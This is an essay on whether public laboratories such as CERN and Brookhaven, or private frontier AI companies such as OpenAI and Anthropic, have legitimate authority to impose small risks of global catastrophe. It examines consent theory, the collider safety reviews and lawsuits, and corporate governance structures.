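# Public laboratories and private companies as imposers of global catastrophic risk: does a public mandate make a difference?

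## What does it mean to impose a catastrophic risk on people who have not agreed to it?

Some institutions do work that carries a small or disputed chance of killing very large numbers of people. A few are public, such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which operates under a treaty between states, and the national laboratories owned by the United States government, several of which work on nuclear weapons. Others are private companies, including the frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The worst accident at any of these institutions would kill people on every continent, and hardly any of those people have had a say in the work. Whether a public body has a right to run such a risk when a company does not is a question of political philosophy and law as well as engineering.

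To impose a risk on someone is to do something that raises their chance of being harmed. A driver who speeds past a school and hits nobody has still imposed a risk on the children. Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, observes that people take risks, run them or impose them, and that it matters morally whether someone seeking a fortune risks their own life or another person's. Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, draws a similar line between the dangers of eating saturated fat, which people mostly choose, and those of a liquefied natural gas plant, which other people mostly choose for them. A global catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on a worldwide scale, up to human extinction, so nobody can escape it by moving away, as people living near a gas plant sometimes can.

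### Four questions about one machine

Suppose a machine would produce knowledge of great medical value but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people now alive. People who argue about such a machine tend to confuse four questions. The first is whether the risk is worth taking, which depends on the danger, the benefit and the alternatives. The second is whether switching the machine on is legal, which depends on the law where it stands. A new kind of machine is often legal only because no legislature has considered it. The third is whether people accept the machine, which we could learn from a good survey. The fourth is whether those who decided to build it had the right to decide.

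Legitimacy here means the right to take a decision that binds or endangers others. Many scholars, following the sociologist Max Weber, use the word differently and call an authority legitimate when the people under it regard it as legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that political philosophers call this de facto authority and ask separately whether the authority has the right to rule. A legitimate decision can still be a bad one, as when a parliament exercises its right to vote for a machine that is not worth its dangers. A good result also does not create the right afterwards. Someone who empties a neighbour's savings account, invests the money and returns double still had no right to take it.

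Most of the philosophy of authority concerns rulers who give orders. A laboratory that endangers people gives them no orders, so they cannot resist it by disobeying, as they could an illegitimate ruler.

A public mandate is a task that a treaty, a statute or an elected government gives to an institution, usually with public money. Authorization is permission, from a body entitled to give it, for a specific activity to go ahead with its risks. An institution can have a broad mandate to do physics without having authorization to run a particular machine. Accountability is the duty to answer to someone who can demand reasons and impose consequences, such as cutting a budget or dismissing a director. Nobody would be left to do this after an extinction, so for the largest risks an institution has to be held accountable before the machine runs.

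### Eight thousand expected deaths

The usual way to measure the danger is to multiply the probability of the accident by the number of people it would kill:

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

Risk analysts often use "risk" to mean the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), this usage entered their field with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American study of nuclear power accidents, and is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines.

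The figure is useful partly because it shows how much a tiny probability can amount to. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for a lethal risk too small to be of concern are one in 100,000 and one in a million. The machine gives each person on Earth a one-in-a-million chance of dying from it, so a regulator who looked at individuals one at a time might approve it, even though it causes as many expected deaths as a programme that picks 8,000 people at random from the world's population and kills them. The machine and the programme are equally dangerous for each individual, which is a good argument for treating them alike.

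Many people doubt that they are alike, because the machine will kill nobody or everybody, never 8,000 people. Hansson shows why this matters using road traffic. If 300 people a year are expected to die with compulsory seat belts and 400 without them, those figures are a good forecast, because accidents are so numerous that chance evens out. But a 0.001 chance of an event that kills fifty people and a 0.1 chance of an event that kills one give expected deaths of 0.05 and 0.1, and someone who picks the lower figure does not know whether fewer people will die as a result. Hansson sees no compelling reason to decide a single case like this by expected deaths.

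A defender of the figure of 8,000 expected deaths can reply that no decision stands alone. Hansson grants that averaging works again when a single rule covers many decisions, such as all the safety standards for cars. He adds that some extremes, including nuclear war, would not average out even if every human decision followed the rule. The invented machine has the same problem. If the world built a thousand of them, the chance that at least one would kill everyone would be about 0.1 per cent. With a million, it would be about 63 per cent, and there would be no later decisions to make up for the loss. This defeats the argument from the long run, which is the one people most often give for counting expected deaths, but it doesn't affect the argument from equal individual danger. The figure also counts only the living. Extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, and anyone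 who cares about that loss will think 8,000 far too low.

The one-in-a-million figure is itself an estimate. Hansson argues that for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the danger. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the safety argument contains a mistake and that, if it does, the machine has one chance in a thousand of killing everyone. That possibility adds another one in a million to the risk, which doubles the expected deaths to about 16,000.

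Counting expected deaths also leaves out who gains and who bears the danger. Hansson gives the example of a polluting factory whose benefits to Sweden as a whole exceed the harm to health, but whose neighbours bear all of that harm and get only a small share of the benefits. He thinks disputes over nuclear power have been similar. Its supporters stress how small the risks are, while its opponents object to risking an unlikely calamity at all. A more exact probability would not address that objection.

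### Why individual consent cannot do the work

People who willingly accept a risk have little to complain about, so the natural test of whether someone has the right to decide on a risk is whether the people exposed to it agreed. In *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values*, the philosopher Douglas MacLean (2006) treats consent as fundamental to moral justification, as what separates employment from servitude and life-saving surgery from assault with a deadly weapon. The idea is strictest in medicine, where informed consent means that a patient understands what the doctor proposes and is free to refuse it. During the twentieth century, this doctrine replaced an older trust that the doctor knew best, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*.

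A patient can have this power because the operation concerns one body. If she refuses, the man in the next bed can still have his. Running the machine exposes everyone to the risk, so one person's right to refuse it would be a right to stop it for the whole world. If only one person in a million objected, any one of those 8,000 people could block it. Infants could neither consent nor refuse.

Requiring actual consent causes trouble for ordinary activities as well as exotic machines. Hansson notes that under such a rule, any resident could forbid all driving in town, and any neighbour could forbid that resident to heat a house with coal. Everyone would block everyone else, in what he calls "a society of stalemates". A majority vote or a public hearing would be less demanding and may be a good way to decide, but neither is informed consent, since a person who votes no and lives with the danger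 anyway has not consented to it. A procedure modelled on the hospital consent form asks people to accept or reject a finished plan, when they may want to help work out the alternatives.

An appeal to rights meets the same obstacle. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 whether imposing even a slight probability of a harm that violates someone's rights also violates those rights. If so, nobody may drive, since driving always carries some risk of killing someone. Otherwise, there must be a probability below which imposing the risk violates no right, and Nozick doubted that this threshold could be set within a tradition that treats stealing even a pin as a violation.

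Hansson assumes that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks when others may override it. If the total benefit only has to exceed the total risk, one person may profit from another's danger. If each risk has to benefit everyone who bears it, driving would be forbidden, because a stranger's driving does nothing for a pedestrian. Drivers expose one another to the same danger, though, so a rule can allow people to exchange similar risks. It can then be extended to different risks, as when each of two towns puts up with a factory that makes what the other town uses. Such a system could still place the worst dangers on a lower class that gains very little from it. Hansson therefore provisionally adopts the rule that nobody should bear a risk unless it belongs to an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

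Hansson's rule suits car traffic. It fits the machine less well, because hardly anyone the machine endangers will ever have one of their own. The machine's defenders would therefore have to show that the wider system of risks and benefits treats those people fairly. The rule also does not specify who should judge whether it does.

### What could stand in for consent

MacLean (1982), in *Risk and Consent*, doubted that appeals to justice, rights or efficiency would go far in settling how safe is safe enough. He was writing about centralized decisions, which one body makes for a great many people, as when an agency fixes a permitted level of radiation. He argued that these decisions need justification because they impose risks, and that the most promising justification is the consent of the people affected. Since actual consent cannot be obtained from so many people, the justification must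 come from something that resembles it, and MacLean considered other kinds of consent and what a reasonable person would agree to. He described three models, each able to justify more than the one before it but also more controversial.

The further a model of consent moves from a person's actual agreement, the more decisions it can cover, and the more easily that person can object that they never agreed. Two well-known substitutes for actual consent show this.

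Tacit consent is fairly close to actual consent, because it infers agreement from what people do. MacLean supposes that some form of it must lie behind driving, but admits that he does not know how it works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on authority, the philosopher A. John Simmons counts behaviour as tacit consent only if everyone understands it as consent, it is clear how and when to give it, and consenting is easy and refusing is not too burdensome. Nobody has done anything that everyone understands as agreeing to the machine. David Hume made a related complaint about inferring consent from the mere fact that people stay in their country. He compared them to a man forced aboard a ship who obeys the captain because the alternative is a stormy sea. People have even less choice about a global risk, since they can leave a country, though with great hardship,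 but cannot leave the Earth.

Hypothetical consent goes further and depends on what people would agree to under suitable conditions. John Rawls imagined citizens who choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it or how likely any place is, and concluded that they would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi let them assume an equal chance of being anyone in the society, and concluded that they would choose the rules with the highest expected utility. Rawls's citizens would presumably reject a machine that could kill everyone, while Harsanyi's would accept it if its benefits outweighed 8,000 expected deaths. Hansson concludes from this debate that even imagined people would not all agree on a single rule for risk. He adds that if they do agree because they all share one rule, the solution comes from that rule rather than from the contract.

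In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, David Enoch argues that hypothetical consent can make a moral difference. His argument relies on a distinction between two things people value in autonomy, nonalienation (roughly, living in keeping with one's own deepest commitments) and sovereignty (having the last word). What someone would have said bears on nonalienation, but the complaint against the machine's builders is mostly about sovereignty.

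Perhaps people can consent to a decision-maker and leave the individual decisions to it. MacLean (1986), in *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis*, considered this possibility for the regulatory agencies that determine acceptable levels of risk. He noted that legislation established most of these agencies but was not meant to let them do whatever they pleased, and he asked how they could justify their decisions by appealing to the consent of the governed.

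### The same machine, built twice

Suppose a treaty organization builds the machine. Twenty governments have signed its founding convention, their parliaments have ratified it and pay for the work, and their delegates vote to switch the machine on. Now suppose a company builds it instead, from the same drawings, with the same engineers and safety review, in a country that has no law on such machines. The company's board votes to switch it on. In both cases, the chance of disaster is one in a million and the expected deaths are 8,000. Neither builder has the informed consent of a farmer in Bolivia whose government did not join the organization and who owns no shares in the company.

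The arithmetic is the same in both cases, yet many people would let the organization go ahead and stop the company. Some theories support them by reserving such choices to states, while others weigh having a say in the decision against getting a good result. The organization has the backing of governments that voters can remove, while the company has only the backing of its owners. But the farmer does not vote in any of the twenty countries, and to her the delegates and the directors are all strangers who weighed her life against a benefit and decided. Anyone who thinks the organization had the right to do this and the company did not has to explain what the treaty adds and why it should matter to her.

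## Who authorizes and checks CERN and the national laboratories?

CERN is the closest real counterpart to the treaty organization in that example. Its authority comes from the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), a treaty that came into force in September 1954. Under Article II, CERN may do only research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and closely related work. It may not work for military requirements, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. An amendment takes effect only when every member state has accepted it in writing, so a majority of governments could not turn CERN into a weapons laboratory if even one objected.

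The member states run CERN through its Council. Each sends up to two delegates and has one vote, however much it pays. One delegate represents the government, which provides the money, and the other represents the country's scientists, as Lübbert (2008) explained to members of the German parliament in *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN*. Contributions depend on national income, and Germany then paid about a fifth of the budget. The Council decides most matters by a simple majority, but it needs two-thirds of all the members to approve a new programme, such as an accelerator, or to appoint or dismiss the Director-General, who runs the laboratory.

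German voters therefore have an indirect say in what CERN does. They elect a parliament, the parliament supports a government, the government sends delegates, and the delegates choose the programme and the person in charge of it. But other governments can outvote Germany. CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government, and Lübbert concludes that neither a single state nor the European Union can determine what CERN does. A government that loses a vote can usually withdraw from the programme and stop paying for it, but its citizens would still be in danger if the machine could destroy the Earth.

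Those citizens cannot sue CERN at home either. A 2004 protocol gives the organization immunity from its member states' courts in its official activities, as Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), noted in a case about the Large Hadron Collider. The immunity is sensible, because without it any member could steer CERN through its own judges. But it also means that someone who thinks CERN's work may kill her has to rely on her government to object, and people outside the member states have no government on the Council.

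### Who reviewed the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider is a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border that collides beams of protons at almost the speed of light. Before it started in 2008, critics feared that the collisions would create microscopic black holes that would grow until they swallowed the planet. The environmental assessments under Swiss and French law could not address this fear because, as Lübbert explains, they covered only conventional harms such as air pollution, waste water, noise and lorry traffic. He saw little point in adding doomsday scenarios to the procedure, because each one applies to a single machine and would probably never come up again in the same form.

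CERN therefore appointed its own reviewers. The LHC Safety Study Group, six particle physicists of whom five came from institutions outside CERN, reported in 2003 that it could find no conceivable threat. Its main argument was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, cause similar collisions all the time and have never set off a catastrophe. Critics replied that whatever a cosmic ray creates in the atmosphere passes through the Earth too quickly to do damage, while two beams colliding head-on could leave a black hole almost at rest. CERN then commissioned a second report from a new LHC Safety Assessment Group, which again found no danger. CERN had outside experts check the report's claims and published it in June 2008.

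White dwarfs and neutron stars provided a good answer to the critics' point. They are extremely dense and, as the Bundesverfassungsgericht summarized the argument, could not exist if tiny black holes were able to destroy bodies in space. The physics was thus sounder than the procedure. Lübbert did not doubt the first group's competence, but he understood why opponents thought it too close to CERN and wanted a neutral body to start again. He thought this was only partly possible because the field is so specialized.

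### The lawsuits in Hawaii, Germany and Strasbourg

In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and CERN in a federal court in Hawaii. They argued that the American agencies should have assessed the environmental effects of CERN's Large Hadron Collider before helping to build it. The court's decision, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), states that the agencies had contributed $531 million, less than 10 per cent of the $5.84 billion construction cost, and that the United States could attend CERN Council meetings but not vote. According to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA Save the World* (2009), the court held that this did not amount to a "major federal action", the condition for requiring an environmental impact statement.

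Wagner appealed and lost again. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit judges held that a speculative fear of future harm did not give him standing, the right to bring the case. They added that the United States did not control CERN, and that CERN had never been properly served with the legal papers and was not a party, so a ruling in Wagner's favour would not have changed anything there.

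The German case went further into the substance. A German citizen living in Zurich asked the courts to make her government press CERN to limit the collider to energies that older machines had already used. The Bundesverfassungsgericht accepted that the state has a duty to protect life, and that the greater the possible harm, the smaller the probability that triggers this duty. It required that the current state of science and technology practically exclude harm on an apocalyptic scale. Under this standard, if experts discuss a comprehensible way for such a catastrophe to happen, or cannot fully rule it out, the state must take precautions and must not take part in the activity itself. Everyone in a technological society has to bear the uncertainty that remains beyond such reasonable doubt.

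The court nevertheless rejected the complaint as inadmissible. According to the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), it found the woman "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about". The judges said that the executive should weigh rival scientific opinions and that they would only check whether it had done so responsibly. They feared that otherwise nuclear physicists could never run an experiment, because they always disagree about something. In August 2008, critics led by the German chemist Otto Rössler had also asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop the collider, but it refused to order a halt.

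The German ruling comes closest to a legal standard for this kind of danger. It is stricter than weighing expected deaths against benefits, because no amount of medical progress would make up for a real chance of the apocalypse. But the German government, one of the twenty governments that owned the project, decided whether CERN met the standard.

### Contractors and self-regulation in the United States

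The US Department of Energy does not answer to treaty partners. It owns 17 national laboratories and hires contractors to run all but one of them. In the Hawaii case, government lawyers described Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, as a collection of federal buildings and equipment rather than a legal entity. The contractor at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island is Brookhaven Science Associates. Contractors work under authority delegated by the department, which sets the terms and can end them. In 1997, it dismissed Brookhaven's previous contractor after a leak of radioactive tritium.

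Contractors answer to the Department of Energy for safety, and the department largely regulates its own safety. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson 2016) traces this arrangement to 1946, when Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission to take over the wartime bomb project and gave it the power to make safety rules for its own activities. In 1974, Congress split the commission, giving authority over commercial nuclear power to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the research work to an agency that became the Department of Energy three years later. The new regulator had no authority over the department's own facilities, with a few exceptions connected to commercial power and waste.

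In the 1990s, Congress considered bills to put the Department of Energy under outside regulators. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force supported the idea in 1999, arguing that it would end the conflict of interest inherent in self-regulation and bring the department's safety culture closer to that of commercial industry, but the effort stalled. Johnson thinks the department has regulated itself badly, citing examples such as radioactive waste buried in cardboard boxes. Companies that run government laboratories answer to the department that hired them rather than to an independent regulator like the one that oversees private power reactors.

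### The Brookhaven collider

In 2000, Brookhaven started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which collides gold nuclei at 99.995 per cent of the speed of light. Physicists wanted to recreate the hot matter that existed just after the Big Bang. Some of them also wondered whether the collisions might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical particle of "strange matter". If a strangelet was stable and negatively charged, it might absorb ordinary nuclei until, perhaps many years later, it had converted the Earth into a dense ball about a hundred metres across.

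The public heard about the strangelet risk in 1999, when the physicist Frank Wilczek replied in a magazine to readers worried about black holes. He dismissed that worry and then mentioned strangelets, adding that a disaster was not plausible. Brookhaven's director appointed Wilczek and three other physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Jack Sandweiss, to review the danger. Jaffe told a student newspaper that the director was in a difficult position because ignoring an absurd safety question would damage the laboratory's reputation, but taking it seriously would make it look legitimate.

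The panel excluded a disaster on theoretical grounds and then cited the moon's survival as evidence, since the moon has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. If the moon has survived 10,000 times as many comparable collisions as the collider will make, the chance that the collider destroys the Earth is unlikely to be much above one in 10,000. One of the panel's models gave roughly this bound, and the panel wrote that it left a comfortable margin of error.

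A probability bound is an upper limit, so the true risk could be anywhere from zero up to it. Even so, Johnson calculates that a one-in-10,000 chance of losing the entire human population equates to more than 700,000 certain deaths. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent objected that no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a figure. The panel then refined its calculation, lowered the bound to one in 100,000, deleted the word "comfortable" and said that it would not try to define an acceptable risk. The new bound still allows for up to about 70,000 expected deaths.

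The critics made an arithmetic error too. Kent's 2004 article gave the panel's original bound as one in 5,000. Johnson repeated this number in his own article, later found that he could not derive it, and wrote to Kent, who corrected it to one in 10,000 in 2015.

Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rújula and Ulrich Heinz published a separate study in 1999 while working at CERN, which planned similar experiments. They considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. If these collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would drift into stars and blow them up, and astronomers would see many more exploding stars than they do. From this they bounded the risk at one in 500 million per year, and their "extremely conservative conclusion" was that Brookhaven could safely run the collider for 500 million years.

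Kent pointed out that this does not follow. If the chance of disaster each year were one in 500 million, the chance of at least one disaster in 500 million years would be about 63 per cent. The Brookhaven panel was also wrong to write that the CERN result was a hundred million times lower than safety required. A risk a hundred million times higher than one in 500 million is one in five per year, and at that rate a disaster would probably destroy the Earth within about five years.

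Both studies also relied on assumptions that nobody could test. The moon argument used iron nuclei because collisions between gold nuclei, which are more than three times as heavy, are too rare there to count. The argument from exploding stars needs strangelets that survive long enough to reach a star. Kent noted that strangelets lasting more than a millionth of a second but less than a million years could destroy the Earth if made in a laboratory, while almost none of those made in space would leave a trace. He also acknowledged that the panel's case did not depend only on these bounds. Johnson adds that all serious commentators thought a disaster improbable. The faults in the two papers are evidence about the reviewers but provide little evidence about strangelets.

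The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner questioned the reviewers' interests. All four members of the Brookhaven panel either planned to take part in the collider's experiments or wanted the results for their own theories. Physicists may judge a tiny risk worth taking because they get the discovery, even though they would die with everyone else in a catastrophe. Johnson compares this to the astronaut Mike Mullane, who stayed on the upper deck of his space shuttle to watch re-entry after the time to return to his seat. His job in an emergency was to open the escape hatch beside that seat. He accepted a little more danger in return for the view, but his four colleagues on board had to bear the extra danger too.

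It took an outsider to notice that the word "comfortable", the 500 million years and the factor of a hundred million all made the machine seem safer than the calculations did. Posner's point does not show that the panel was wrong, and the panel's later, more careful bound was ten times lower than the first.

Johnson contrasts Brookhaven's comfort with its risk bound with the way federal agencies treat private companies. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often treat a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person as a reason to act against a polluter or a food ingredient. The contrast is a little less stark because federal agencies are inconsistent. At contaminated waste sites, the Environmental Protection Agency accepts lifetime risks of up to one in 10,000 for the most exposed people, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission once accepted a cancer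 risk of 1.3 in 10,000 from reactor accidents because of the benefits of nuclear power. However, these limits apply to neighbours of one site or plant, while Brookhaven's bound applied to everyone on Earth at once.

Brookhaven planned to run the collider for ten years. By 2016 the collider was in its fifteenth year, had begun colliding copper and uranium nuclei, and could produce many times more collisions than its original design allowed. Johnson found no new safety assessment. When he asked, the laboratory replied that the collisions so far had caused no problem, which is weak evidence against a process whose effects might take years to appear.

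### Why American courts would probably not hear the case

If a private company had built the Brookhaven collider, its neighbours could have asked a judge for an injunction ordering it to stop. American courts have long granted such injunctions against dangerous businesses, even when the odds of disaster are low. In 1946, a federal appeals court ordered a coal company to stop removing the pillars that held up its mine, because the ground under a railway might sink and derail a train. The judges did so even though they thought an accident might well require an unlikely combination of circumstances.

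Sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody may sue the government without its consent, blocks the same request against a federal agency. When Wagner made the request against the Department of Energy in 1999, the government's lawyers invoked this rule. Challenging a federal experiment in court therefore requires a statute in which Congress has waived immunity, and Johnson examines three such statutes.

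The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows people to sue the government for negligence, but only for money and only after the harm, so it is no use against the end of the world. The Act also has an exception for discretionary functions, meaning decisions that involve a policy judgment, and courts read it broadly. In 1987, an appeals court applied it to claims by people who said atmospheric nuclear tests had injured them. The judges held that safety decisions were part of the testing policy and that a court was ill-equipped to second-guess them. In 2012, another court applied it to the claim of a bomb technician hurt during a training exercise at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, when a government employee winched a wrecked car she was leaning into. On that reading, the exception would surely cover running a particle collider.

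The Administrative Procedure Act, also from 1946, is more promising. Under it, courts can set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, [or] an abuse of discretion". But Congress wrote it for the work of governing, mainly making rules and deciding individual cases. It has little to do with activities like experiments, which a university or a company could also carry out if it had the money. It also excludes decisions that the law commits to an agency's discretion, and scholars and judges have disagreed for decades about what this means. Johnson concludes that a determined court could use the Act to review a dangerous experiment, but that a reluctant one would find plenty of reasons not to.

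Most plaintiffs have relied on the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires agencies to publish a study of the effects of any major action that may significantly harm the environment. A court can check that the agency has taken a "hard look" at those effects, but it cannot forbid a danger that the agency has considered and accepted. In 1997, opponents sued under the Act over NASA's Cassini probe, which carried plutonium and was due to swing past the Earth on its way to Saturn. NASA put the chance of an accident during this manoeuvre below one in a million and predicted about 5,000 additional cancer deaths if one happened. The court found that NASA had considered everything the Act required and refused to second-guess its expert judgment.

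NASA had calculated a three-in-a-trillion chance that a software error would send Cassini off course. Cassini passed the Earth safely in August 1999. Weeks later, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because some software used English instead of metric units.

These obstacles leave a gap in judicial review that Congress never chose to create. Both 1946 statutes date from before agencies ran enormous experiments, and Johnson thinks neither was designed for them. He wants courts to hear such cases whenever a federal project plausibly threatens an irreversible catastrophe. Congress could invite them to do so, or judges could reinterpret the existing law.

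Johnson (2021) argues in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts* that judges can evaluate the people who assessed the risk even if they cannot evaluate the particle physics. Their inability to evaluate the physics is the usual objection to court review, and the judges in the German and American cases plainly felt it themselves. But a judge with no physics can find out who appointed the reviewers, whether they stood to gain, how new the underlying theory is and which assumptions nobody has tested. Asking these questions would have exposed most of the problems at Brookhaven, though not how likely a strangelet was. A judge who found the review unsatisfactory would still have had to decide whether to stop the machine. A court that hears such a case provides a check on the laboratory, but that does not settle whether anyone has authorized the risk.

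### Did anyone vote on the risk?

CERN's Council approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994, and the United States agreed to contribute in December 1997. CERN's first safety group reported in 2003, so the Council approved the machine years before CERN had studied whether it could destroy the Earth. Lübbert's account of the safety reviews mentions no later Council vote on that question. The closest the Council came was in 2008, when its Scientific Policy Committee, a group of outside scientists who advise it, endorsed the second safety report.

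In the United States, Congress paid for the Brookhaven collider and had decided long before to let the agency in charge regulate its own safety. Johnson describes no vote on strangelets, but he does give one example of explicit authorization at the top of government. NASA needs the president's approval to launch a spacecraft with a plutonium power supply, so an elected official has to take responsibility for that danger.

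Voting for a project can authorize its risks if the voters know about them. A parliament that pays for a motorway need not vote separately on the deaths, because everyone knows about car crashes. A defender of CERN or Brookhaven might make the same argument, but delegates can hardly have authorized a danger that nobody had put to them. The better defence is that the Council had both reports by the summer of 2008 and could have stopped the collider, for instance by refusing to fund it, but chose not to. That is a form of approval, although a weak one, since delegates who let a finished machine start never have to give reasons. Johnson doubts that politicians would examine such a risk closely in any case, because the danger sounds like the plot of a bad film, the harm might take years to appear, and no voters would be left to blame them.

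CERN expects the Council to make a similar decision around 2028, on the proposed Future Circular Collider. The collider would sit in a ring about 91 kilometres around, and its first stage would cost around 15 billion Swiss francs. CERN had 20 member states when the Large Hadron Collider started, and 25 after Slovenia became a member in June 2025. In December 2025, CERN announced that private donors had pledged about €860 million towards the new collider. They include the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, a fund set up by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, and the businessmen John Elkann and Xavier Niel.

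The Convention permits gifts if their conditions are consistent with CERN's purposes. Donors get no vote, but their money makes a costly machine easier for governments to accept. Approval would require votes from 17 of the 25 members. Unless the Council decides to consider safety separately, a delegate who wants the physics research but doubts the safety case will have only one vote to cover both.

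## To whom do the companies building frontier AI answer?

A CERN delegate who has doubts about a collider casts one vote on behalf of a government. At the companies that train the most capable AI models, directors, founders, shareholders and a few trustees hold the votes. Three of the leading companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Governments have begun to restrict some releases, but the companies still decide what to train and, in most cases, when to release it.

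### What directors owe to people who own no shares

A company's board appoints the chief executive and can order managers to abandon a dangerous project, but directors owe their legal duties to the company and its shareholders. In Delaware, where all three companies are incorporated, courts rarely second-guess decisions that directors make in good faith and on reasonable information.

Directors can be liable if they make no attempt to monitor a danger central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice-cream maker after contaminated products killed three people, because the complaint alleged that the board had no system for overseeing food safety. But the shareholder was suing on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to the company rather than to the victims' families.

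OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a legal form that widens the interests directors consider. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The farmer in Bolivia is one of the people affected, but she cannot enforce this duty because Delaware's corporation statute lets only stockholders sue over it. In a listed company, they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic conceded in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form permits directors to weigh other people's interests but does not make them accountable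 to those people.

Investors can stop a company by refusing it money, though they usually invest because they want it to grow. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent, but that their shares carry no general voting rights. The company kept about $117 billion from its flotation in November 2026 and the private share sale alongside it, so for now no single investor could stop it by refusing it money.

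Anthropic has also promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. It would still owe this money if it went a year without new models. Suppliers have contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent, although Zinner cautions that this does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had similarly agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, its main investor. These contracts give the companies' backers a reason to keep the companies running.

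### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI's board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and four days later Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about safety, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The episode therefore did not test whether a board could stop a dangerous model, but it did show that a board with the legal right to remove a chief executive can still lose if staff and investors side with him.

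Because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and state attorneys general supervise charities, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had leverage when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. They agreed not to oppose the change if certain conditions were met. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the company and appoints and removes all its directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

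Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the agreements, counts 20 concessions. The one it regards as most important requires that, in decisions on safety and security, the company's directors consider only OpenAI's mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit all of humanity. This is stricter than the balancing required of Anthropic's directors because it excludes profit from the decision. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* lists further conditions. Foundation directors must report to the attorneys general twice a year, and senior company staff must do so every quarter. The foundation must also give 21 days' notice before anyone restricts its powers. The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the terms.

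Of the three companies, OpenAI therefore comes closest to answering to public officials for how it is run, through the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware. But they supervise the arrangement and do not judge whether a particular model is safe. Their leverage also came from OpenAI's history as a charity, so they would have had much less over a company that had been for-profit from the start.

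Critics doubt that the foundation would use its powers. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted one critic, Robert Weissman, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. OpenAI has since separated the two boards somewhat. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the chief executive or his delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The safety committee can intervene, but it does not have to approve the release first.

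### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's founders divided control of the company between a trust and themselves. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, enough to elect the other three. Ordinary shareholders split the remaining 49.9 per cent. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that these shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

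The trust has four members and one vacancy. Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other members are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. Having no stake gives them an advantage over the Brookhaven reviewers, who all wanted the collider's results. But nobody outside the trust elects them or can easily replace them, and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, described the arrangement to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

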